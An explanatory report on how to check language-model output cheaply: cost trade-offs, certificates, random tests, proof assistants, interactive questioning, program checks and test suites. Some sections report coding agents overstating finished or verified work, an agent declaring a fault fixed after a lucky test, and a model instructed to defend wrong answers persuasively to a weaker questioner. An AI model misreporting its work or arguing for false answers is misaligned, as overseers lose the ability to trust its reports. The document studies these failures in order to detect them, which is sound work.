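# Checking the output of language models without redoing the task

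## What a check does and when it pays for itself

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in reply to text. People use language models to answer questions, write software, summarise documents and extract figures from contracts, and companies increasingly have them carry out long jobs with many steps. The models make mistakes that are often hard to spot, because a wrong answer is as fluent and orderly as a right one. For example, an invented citation has authors, a title and a year, and a faulty program usually runs.

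Anyone who depends on the output therefore needs some way to test it. The obvious way is to redo the whole task, but that takes as much work as doing it the first time. Researchers and engineers have built many tests that take less work, from short programs that add up a column of figures to second models that read the first model's work. In this report, a *checker* is whatever performs the test, whether a program, a database lookup, a model or a person. The usual term in papers is "verifier". Checkers also cost money and make mistakes, accepting some wrong outputs and flagging some correct ones. Whether a check is worth running depends on how its expense and mistakes compare with the harm from the errors it catches.

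### The checking loop

Suppose a company has a model read its suppliers' invoices and enter each one in the accounts. The model's output is a record with a supplier number, a list of items and a total. A program extracts two testable claims from the record, that the items add up to the total and that the supplier number appears in the company's register. A checker tests these claims and returns a verdict, which may be pass or fail or a score between 0 and 1. Based on the verdict, the system can accept the record, reject it, send it back for repair, or escalate it to a more expensive and more reliable checker, such as a clerk.

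*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the last part of this loop as a rule that uses the score from a weak check to choose one of three actions: accept the output, reject it, or consult a strong check. A weak check takes few resources but can be wrong, while the strong check's result is treated as correct. Setting the score cut-offs is a separate problem. The output can be a finished answer or a single step of reasoning, so the loop may run once per task or dozens of times.

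A checker can only find errors that show up in the material it is given. The addition test catches a misread price, because the sum no longer matches, but it never catches a wrong invoice date. The choice of what to extract also largely determines how much work the check takes. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, sorts tasks by whether checking takes less work than solving. Running a piece of code, putting a sum through a calculator or clicking on a link takes less work than producing it did, but checking a translation properly requires translating the passage again. Yang puts the extraction of figures from irregular documents in the same group as translation, because someone must find the table and read it to confirm a number. Yet Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, a study of document work in regulated finance, names field extraction as a case where checking takes much less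 work than producing. They probably have different outputs in mind. A reader can confirm a number in a few seconds if it comes with the sentence containing it, but otherwise has to go back through the whole document.

Using a tool to do a step of the task differs from using it to check the step afterwards. A calculator does part of the work if the model sends it the invoice items and copies the sum into the record, whereas a program that adds up the items in the completed record and compares the result with the total is checking the work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a mathematical model of what such systems cost, in which a tool returns new content to the task and a verifier returns only a tag such as accept or reject. The distinction matters because a tool's result goes into the output untested. If the model gives the calculator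 the wrong items, the total will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The same software can serve in either role. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system for building web applications in which a separate evaluating model used a browser to look for faults by clicking through the running application as a user would.

### Why doing the task again is a poor check

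Running the task *n* times costs about *n* times as much as running it once, and a person or program must then compare the results. The comparison is easy for a single number or a multiple-choice answer, but not for longer work. Two runs of a summarisation task never give identical prose, as Ahuja notes, and the claims come out in a different order.

Even where comparison is easy, agreement between runs is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. If a model were wrong 5% of the time and its mistakes were independent, two runs would both be wrong only once in 400 times. But runs of the same model share the same training and the same input, including anything misleading in it, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call the extreme case a self-consistent error, where all the sampled answers to a question mean the same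 thing and are wrong, so comparing more samples will not reveal the error.

For numerical estimates the limit has an exact form. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split the error of each answer into the model's overall bias μ, an error that belongs to the question and that every run on it shares, and a remainder that varies from run to run. Write *A* for the variance of the shared part across questions and *B* for the average variance of the remainder. If the runs are otherwise independent, the average of *N* answers has an expected squared error of

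μ² + *A* + *B*/*N*.

More runs shrink only the last term. If ρ = *A*/(*A* + *B*) is the shared fraction of the variance, *N* runs are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent runs, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. When half the variance is shared, thirty runs are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Taking a vote can even make things worse. As more answers come in, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that if this answer is wrong, further samples only make the wrong result more certain. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote over a hundred attempts has a chance of about 1%. The chance that at least one of just ten attempts is right is about 97%, but voting provides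 no way to recognise the right answer. Using a different model for the second attempt only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that different models tend to make the same errors, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models.

### Misses, false alarms and the worth of a flag

Four counts describe how well a checker tells right from wrong. The ones below are invented, for 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong.

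| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 40 (caught errors) | 10 (false accepts) | 50 |
| Output is correct | 95 (false rejects) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A false accept is a wrong output that the checker passes. A false reject, or false alarm, is a correct output that it flags. The detection rate *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-reject rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates, because this checker is right on 89.5% of outputs, while a rule that passed everything would be right on 95% and detect no errors.

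The mistakes also have different consequences. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) observes that when a product marks answers as verified, a false accept reduces users' trust and a false alarm takes up reviewers' time. For a financial firm that screens clients against a reference list, Ahuja counts a missed match as a regulatory incident and a false match as an operating cost.

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is that the output is really wrong. That probability, the precision of a flag, depends on the share *p* of outputs that are wrong:

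precision = *p*·*d* / (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

In the table, precision is 40 out of 135, about 30%. If the model improves until only one output in 200 is wrong and the checker stays the same, 10,000 outputs yield 40 caught errors and 995 false alarms, and precision drops below 4%. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) apply the formula to checkers that look for invented references in scientific papers, using about 2% as a realistic share of false references. A flag there is an accusation against a named author, so they recommend treating it as a prompt for human review and not as a finding. For a given *p*, the checker with the higher ratio of *d* to *f* has the more precise flags.

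Some checkers return no verdict on some outputs. A database, for example, cannot confirm a paper it does not list. Coverage is the share of outputs, or of the claims within one, that a checker can give a verdict on, and the other figures mean little without it. A checker that has a detection rate of 80% but covers only half the outputs will catch about 40% of all errors, provided that errors are equally common in the other half and nobody else checks it. Errors may well be more common there if the undecided cases are the hard ones. Kim and colleagues therefore score checkers in three ways, leaving undecided cases out, counting them as passes, and counting them as flags, so that a checker cannot look better by abstaining.

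### The break-even rule

A simple version of the rule comes from factories. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that under certain conditions a manufacturer should inspect either every incoming part or none. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the manufacturer should inspect if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product with a bad part in it. One of Deming's examples is a maker of television sets that paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing would break even if one circuit in a hundred were bad. The actual share was 15 in 100,000, so the company, which tested every circuit, lost almost $0.30 on each. Another example is a department store that paid $0.25 to inspect a transaction and $500 to correct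 a mistake later, so one mistake in a thousand transactions was enough to justify inspecting them all.

Deming's rule assumes a perfect inspection. A checker that misses some errors and raises false alarms needs a longer one. It pays when

*p*·*d*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*r*.

The left side is the expected gain per output, where *L* is the loss avoided for each caught error. On the right, *c* is the cost of running the check once and *r* is the cost of handling a false alarm. With *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, the rule reduces to *p* > *c*/*L*, which is Deming's rule. *L* is the loss avoided minus the cost of repair, so if a mistake would cost $60 later and costs $10 to fix now, *L* is $50. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models office work in which an employee who catches an error redoes the task by hand, and that repair can cancel much of the saving.

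The checker in the table has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. If *L* = $50, *c* = $0.10 and *r* = $5, then at an error rate of *p* = 5% the gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2.00 per output. The cost is $0.10 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $5 = $0.575, so the gain is more than three times the cost. At *p* = 0.5%, the gain is $0.20 and the cost is about $0.60, so the company loses about 40 cents on every output it checks. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.5%.

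Most of that cost comes from false alarms. At the lower error rate, the check would lose money even if it were free to run, because handling false alarms alone costs about $0.50 per output. Cutting the false-reject rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the total cost to about $0.15, and the check would save money again.

A better model can thus make the same check not worth running. This happened in Anthropic's application builder. After a move from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the building model could reliably do many jobs alone that used to need the evaluator, and for those the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead". It was still worth its cost on the harder parts. Whether to run a check therefore depends on the error rate for that kind of task, and an average over easy and hard tasks can give the wrong answer for both. The errors a better model still makes may also be harder to catch, which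 lowers *d*. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests that models gain less from checking their own answers as they get stronger. But people also give better models jobs where errors cost more, which raises *L*. At an error rate of 0.5%, the check in the example pays for itself again once *L* passes about $150.

All this assumes that unchecked outputs are used, but sometimes the alternative to checking an output is not using it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes this case for agents, language models that act in steps and call tools, when they decide whether to rely on something stored earlier. A check then has value only if its result could change the decision and it costs less than the expected loss it avoids. Suppose an invoice record costs $10 to prepare by hand and $500 if it is wrong. At a 5% error rate, an unchecked record carries an expected loss of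 $25, so the company is better off preparing it by hand. Among records that pass the check, only 10 in 865 are wrong, which lowers the expected loss to less than $6. Using those records saves about $3.65 per record checked, and the check costs ten cents. If a wrong record cost $1,000, even one that passed would carry an expected loss of more than $11. The check would then have no value, because the company would prepare every record by hand whatever the result.

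The cost of running a check is easy to find out, but the cost of a missed error and the error rate are harder to measure. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, does not dispute the logic of Deming's formula but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to reputation, and that it grows the further downstream the defect is found. The error rate is hardest to measure when it is small. At a true rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 outputs contains one error on average and none more than a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of whether the rate is below 1.5%. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result about calibration, the property that outputs scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. If the tolerance has to shrink in proportion to the error rate, the number of labelled examples needed to verify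 calibration grows at least as the inverse square of that rate, so halving the errors can quadruple the labels needed. When Deming advised factories to stop inspecting, he added that they should still inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process has not changed. The same condition applies to checking model outputs.

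## Answers that come with their own proof: certificates and random tests

The break-even rule needs a detection rate and a false-reject rate. For most checkers, both must be estimated from labelled examples, but for a few kinds of task they can be derived mathematically in advance. Computer scientists began studying such tasks long before language models existed. The checks they developed work equally well on a model's answer, because they test the answer and assume nothing about how it was produced.

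These checks work because confirming an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that 83 and 97 are its factors takes a single multiplication. The factors are a *certificate*, extra material supplied with an answer that makes its correctness easy to test. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether all of these problems can also be solved quickly in this sense is the unresolved P versus NP question. For many of them, every known method of solution takes vastly longer on large cases than the check does.

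### Freivalds' test

Some answers can be checked with a random test instead of a certificate. Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows each takes *n*³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a claimed product *C* of two matrices *A* and *B* without recomputing it. The checker makes a list *r* of *n* entries, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the outcome with *C* times *r*. Each of the three matrix-by-list products takes only *n*² multiplications.

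Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], whose product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a model returns 51 instead of 50 as the last entry. There are four possible lists:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

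Two of the four lists expose the error, and for any wrong product at least half of all lists do. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. For two lists *r* that differ only in their *j*-th entry, entry *i* of *Dr* is the same constant plus *D*ᵢⱼ times *r*ⱼ, which cannot be zero for both *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*ⱼ = 1. At least one list in each such pair therefore exposes the error, and a wrong product survives *k* rounds with a probability of at most 2^−*k*. For matrices with 1,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product passes them all with a probability of less than one in a million.

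A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact, though rounding can make two equal results look different. With no false alarms to handle, the break-even rule simplifies to *p*·*d*·*L* > *c*, with *d* at least 1 − 2^−*k*. The rounds of this test are independent because the checker supplies the randomness, whereas repeated runs of a model tend to share their mistakes. The checker must choose *r* at random after receiving the answer, since anyone who knew *r* beforehand could construct a wrong product that passes.

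### Programs that supply a witness

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave the idea a general form in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests a program's answer to a single input, and may run the same program on other inputs as part of the test. It must accept the answers of a program that is always right, and reject a wrong answer with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes.

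Suppose a program reports that two networks of numbered points have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of them, renumbers its points at random, and asks the program whether the result has the same structure as the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program will answer yes exactly when the checker picked the first. If they are the same, the renumbered copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program's answer will fail to match the pick half the time, and ten rounds will expose the error with a probability of about 99.9%. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to run faster than the program, partly so that nobody could use a second copy of the program, with the same bugs, as its checker.

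*Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer, gives more of the work to the program, which must return a certificate, or witness, with every answer. For example, a program may state that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. If the program also returns the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, we can rule one out, because any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides the right-hand side, which equals 21. A program that wrongly returned 7 could not produce such a witness, because adding or subtracting multiples of 462 and 1,071 always gives a multiple of 21.

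Users can ask a language model for witnesses in the same way. For a claim that a number is composite, the witness can be its factors. For a claim that a set of conditions can all hold together, it can be a satisfying assignment, which is a value for each variable that a short program substitutes into the conditions. For a claim that a general statement is false, it can be a counterexample. Producing a witness may take the model more work, but checking it takes very little computation.

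Many certificates can prove one answer but not its opposite. An assignment of values can prove that a set of conditions can all hold together, but no known kind of certificate for the opposite answer is short in every case. Similarly, a delivery route of 80 kilometres proves that 80 is possible but doesn't show whether 79 is. A model can also give the right answer with a faulty certificate, in which case the check flags a correct answer.

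### Two disproofs from 2026

The form of an answer can greatly affect how much work it takes to check. *We taught machines to generate answers*, an essay in the Hindustan Times, contrasts two mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026, one 216 characters long and the other about 125 pages.

The short one refutes the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated in 1939. It concerns maps that turn one point into another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the derivatives of a map, shows whether the map is reversible in the neighbourhood of a point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere is reversible as a whole, again by polynomial formulas. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions that breaks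 the rule. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with the coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Anyone can test this in two steps. The first is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls a "tedious but simple calculus exercise". The second is to check by arithmetic that the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which means the map has no inverse of any kind. At the second point, for instance, *xy* is −3/2 and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

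A random test would also work for the determinant, which is a polynomial of degree at most 14. Suppose the checker picks each coordinate at random from a million whole numbers. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, the probability that it equals −2 at the chosen point would be at most 14 in a million.

In the same article, the author reports asking Claude about the history of the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, so a checker that relied on the model's memory would have rejected a correct result.

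In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. No single arrangement of points could have served as a certificate, because the conjecture is about a rate of growth. A disproof needs an argument that, for some fixed δ above zero, arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs exist for infinitely many values of *n*. The model's argument uses algebraic number theory. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version with an explicit δ of about 6 × 10^−38, which is far too small to show up in any set of points that a computer could count.

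The 125 pages probably include the model's reasoning as well as its proof. OpenAI published the two separately, and even the abridged reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to Nan Boyi (2026), of the Chinese news outlet The Paper. *Remarks on the disproof*, by nine mathematicians, reduces the argument to a few pages. One of the nine, Daniel Litt, already knew the number theory involved and soon convinced himself that the proof was right. Victor Wang thought that checking had gone fairly smoothly because the argument was so short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

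### What a Lean proof leaves to check

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a person checking the proof can skip most of the reading. The proof assistant used in most work with language models is Lean. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) built Theo, a system of model agents that translates research papers into Lean. They ran it on seven papers, two of them OpenAI manuscripts, and Lean checked every resulting proof. Five of the seven proofs take some earlier results as given. Theo also found a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

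Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches what its author meant, and no program can settle that, because the original is in ordinary language. For example, subtraction on the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a payment system never lets a balance fall below zero, and a model writes the balances as counting numbers. The theorem is then true whatever the system does, and Lean accepts the proof. A company policy can be mistranslated in the same way when engineers use Lean to check an agent's actions against it.

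Theo narrows the gap in several ways. When a paper needs a concept that Lean's library lacks, the system writes a definition, lists well-known facts that should follow from it, and tries to prove them. Failure to prove one suggests that the definition is wrong. In the payment example, one such fact is that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing, which fails for 3 − 5 + 5. Theo also has one model translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compare the two versions. Before the final check, a separate tool restores the original Lean statement in case the model that wrote the proof has swapped in an easier one.

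Apart from that tool and Lean, these are mostly weak checks by models, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues still had human experts confirm the results. Lean makes the experts' task much smaller, because they have to read the statement, definitions and assumptions closely but can leave the logic of the proof to the program. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used a proof to address one part of the gap. They checked Alpöge's map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and used it to prove that the formulas entered as derivatives are the derivatives of the map.

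### Why a few random lines are not enough

Most of what models write is neither formal nor accompanied by a certificate, and a busy reader may want to check a few lines at random. The 1992 theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs supports such spot checks only for proofs written in a special form. Every true statement with a short certificate, in the sense of NP, has a proof in this form. However long the proof is, a checker needs to read only a fixed number of symbols, chosen using a few coin tosses. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with a probability of at least one half. Repeating the check makes a false accept as unlikely as the user wants.

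This works because the special form is so redundant that any attempt to prove a false statement produces contradictions in a large share of the places where the checker might look. Ordinary prose does not have this property. If one line of a 500-line argument is false, ten lines chosen at random include it only 2% of the time, and a reader would have to check 475 lines to find it with a probability of 95%. Having the model repeat itself does not help, because repetition does not spread the error through the text. Converting the argument into the special form would first require a formal version, which a proof assistant could check in full.

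Freivalds' test avoids the problem because it uses each random list to select about half the entries in every row of the matrix and adds them up. A single wrong entry therefore changes one of the sums half the time, however large the matrix is.

### Questioning a model in rounds

In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may be dishonest. The test with the renumbered networks is an early example. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a person questioning a language model and allows for mistakes by either.

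The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let *q* be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and *c* a lower limit on the probability that the person executes the check correctly. In the worst case every slip by the person favours the false claim, which then passes with a probability of

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄*, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it if the rounds run out first. Here δ is now the false-accept probability they will tolerate. With Freivalds' test and perfect execution, each pass doubles the score. A tolerance of 5% requires a score of 20, which takes five passes.

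Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim passes with probability at most δ. If the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops to zero, so it cannot rise on average from one round to the next. A score that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The bound applies to each false claim separately and holds for any strategy the model follows, including one that adapts its replies to earlier questions.

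Average accuracy gives no such assurance, as the paper's simulations illustrate. A second model took the person's place and questioned the first without prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted, unchanged, 7 of the 47 wrong first answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave and 101 of the 151 correct ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the correct ones, so its approval no longer made an answer more likely to be correct. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on the science questions, it succeeded in 6% of the runs, and in 9% when they also told it that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. These figures cover only two strategies, and another might succeed more often.

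The guarantee comes with a risk of false rejects, because a correct claim has to pass every round, and each round needs an adequate reply from the model and a correct check by the person. In an example with 20-row matrices, five rounds of Freivalds' test limit false accepts to 3.3% and guarantee that a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. If the person instead multiplies the matrices directly with the same total effort, the figures are 6.2% for false accepts and 94% for correct products passing.

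The guarantee also requires a claim that is definitely true or false and stays fixed during the review, so a revised answer needs a new review. Above all, it requires a known value of *q*, which has to come from the structure of the task. In the matrix test, *q* is one half. The check is much weaker for a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. A schedule that breaks just one requirement fails a random check only one time in a hundred. With a tolerance of 5% and a person who executes 90% of checks correctly, acceptance takes 332 passed checks, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once. Reviewers may ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, but the score counts only the guaranteed share of random checks.

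The value of *c* is harder to obtain. It must hold at every point in the conversation, even against replies that are accurate but worded to make the check harder, so a success rate averaged over many people does not establish it. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people, and they assumed the values of *c* in their examples.

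## Programs and tools as checkers

Most outputs come without a certificate, but ordinary programs can still test parts of any output that contains figures, records or code. A *deterministic check* uses ordinary code, calls no model and returns the same result each time. Running one takes almost no compute, so *c* is close to zero in the break-even rule. Most of the work is in writing the check and handling its false alarms. The main weakness is that many errors fall outside what the code tests.

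### Three checks on one invoice

Suppose a customer emails an order and an agent has to enter the invoice in the company's database. The agent reports that it has entered invoice 7731 for customer C-1024, with four chairs at $120 and two desks at $85, for a total of $650. Three short programs test the result.

The first program is a schema check, which compares the record with a list of required fields and the type of value each may hold. A pass means the record has the right form. The second program adds up the lines and compares the sum with the total, so a pass means the figures agree with one another. The third looks for the invoice number in the database, and a pass means a record with that number exists.

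| Fault | Fields valid | Total equals sum of lines | Record found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The due date is missing | flags | passes | passes |
| The total is $560 | passes | flags | passes |
| The save failed | passes | passes | flags |
| The order came from customer C-1042 | passes | passes | passes |

All three checks miss the wrong customer number, because C-1024 also belongs to a real customer, the number isn't part of the sum, and the database holds exactly what the agent sent. To catch this error, a checker would have to compare the record with the email. The checks can also miss a misread price. If the agent reads $120 as $210 and calculates the total from that, the lines still add up. The addition test is stronger for a supplier's invoice, where the total comes from the document and not from the agent's reading of the lines.

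Most current models reliably produce JSON, a common text format for data with named fields, but checking their output against a schema misses a large share of errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even among models whose output fitted the required schema more than 97% of the time, 17% to 31% of the values were wrong. Requiring a schema does little to improve the content either. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, with and without an enforced schema. gpt-oss-120b-fast got the content right in 81.3% of cases with the schema and 83.0% without it, while Qwen3-30B did so in 30.7% and 31.3%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

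### Reading the record back

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had put the changes in a different place from the one the request indicated. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that it had verified every requirement. The agents had no access to the real acceptance test and had made up their own.

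A read-back check queries the system again instead of relying on the report. It compares the intended change with the system's current state, and a pass means more when the check compares more of the two. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a *postcondition*, a statement about the system that is true only if every intended effect is in place. For an invoice, it requires that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. The third check in the table looks only for the record, so it would pass an invoice that the database had saved without its second line. A program cannot work out the full postcondition from the tool call alone, so an engineer has to write one for each kind of task.

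A check can also give the wrong result because of when it runs. Some databases take a while to show a new record, and a query in that interval raises a false alarm. A check can also pass just before a fault returns. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a repair task in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write happened to succeed between recurrences. A separate check of the outcome failed all 11 runs. Reading the record back more than once is therefore safer when a change has to last.

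Tools can also fail without an error message when they fetch information. *ToolGate* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns a success code with an empty list of results, which an agent may take to mean that nothing exists. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of check on such replies. An exact check tests a relation that holds for every correctly working tool, such as the numbers of paid and unpaid invoices adding up to the total. A learned check tests a pattern found in earlier good replies, such as a usual range of values, and can raise false alarms. If a check fails again when repeated, the system withholds the reply. If that check's estimated false-alarm rate is too high, the system instead passes the reply on with a warning.

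Read-back happens after the change, when an error may already be hard to undo. Some rules can be checked before the change. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checking company policy just before each write raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate on airline service tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

### What a passed test means

The usual check for program code is a unit test, which runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass means only that the code is right on that input. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over $100. A program that wrongly gives the discount at exactly $100 would still pass tests at $50 and $200.

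A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them, for example that a discount never makes a price negative. Nobody has to supply the expected result for each input, but any wrong result that obeys the rule will pass. A stricter rule is that two versions of a function must return the same result for every input. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to at least 100,000 generated inputs per comparison. But 100,000 random inputs have only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that affects one input in a million.

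Several studies, mostly using SWE-bench Verified, have measured how many wrong programs pass tests. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong. The researchers looked for patches that behaved differently from the project's own fix and examined a sample by hand. They confirmed that 22 were wrong, and half of these would have passed even if the benchmark had run all of the developers' tests.

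Later searches found more wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Ma and colleagues had a model look for an input on which a passing patch and the project's own fix gave different results. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.0% of the 500 issues to 58.2%, a loss of 134 (about 32%) of its 425 passing patches. That loss may overstate the number of wrong patches, since two fixes can differ in a detail that the issue didn't specify.

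Such differences also cause false rejects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* says that developers write a project's tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. In SWE-ABS, the added tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details specific to the project's own fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) explains that the researchers revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Because 53 out of 500 is the share of issues with a bad test, it does not give the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

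Code that passes its tests can still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by models. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may differ for current models.

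### Tests with the same mistake as the code

A model can write both code and tests, which removes much of the work of creating a test suite. But if it takes the expected results from faulty code, the tests will treat the fault as correct behavior. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

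Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The others gave the same result on both versions. In one case the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. Test generators usually keep only tests that pass on the code they are given, so they would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault. Tests that pass only on the faulty code miss the fault now and raise a false alarm when someone corrects it later.

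One remedy is to write the expected results from the requirements before anyone looks at the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had models do this without access to the code or examples. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's behavior, though accuracy varied widely across models and bugs.

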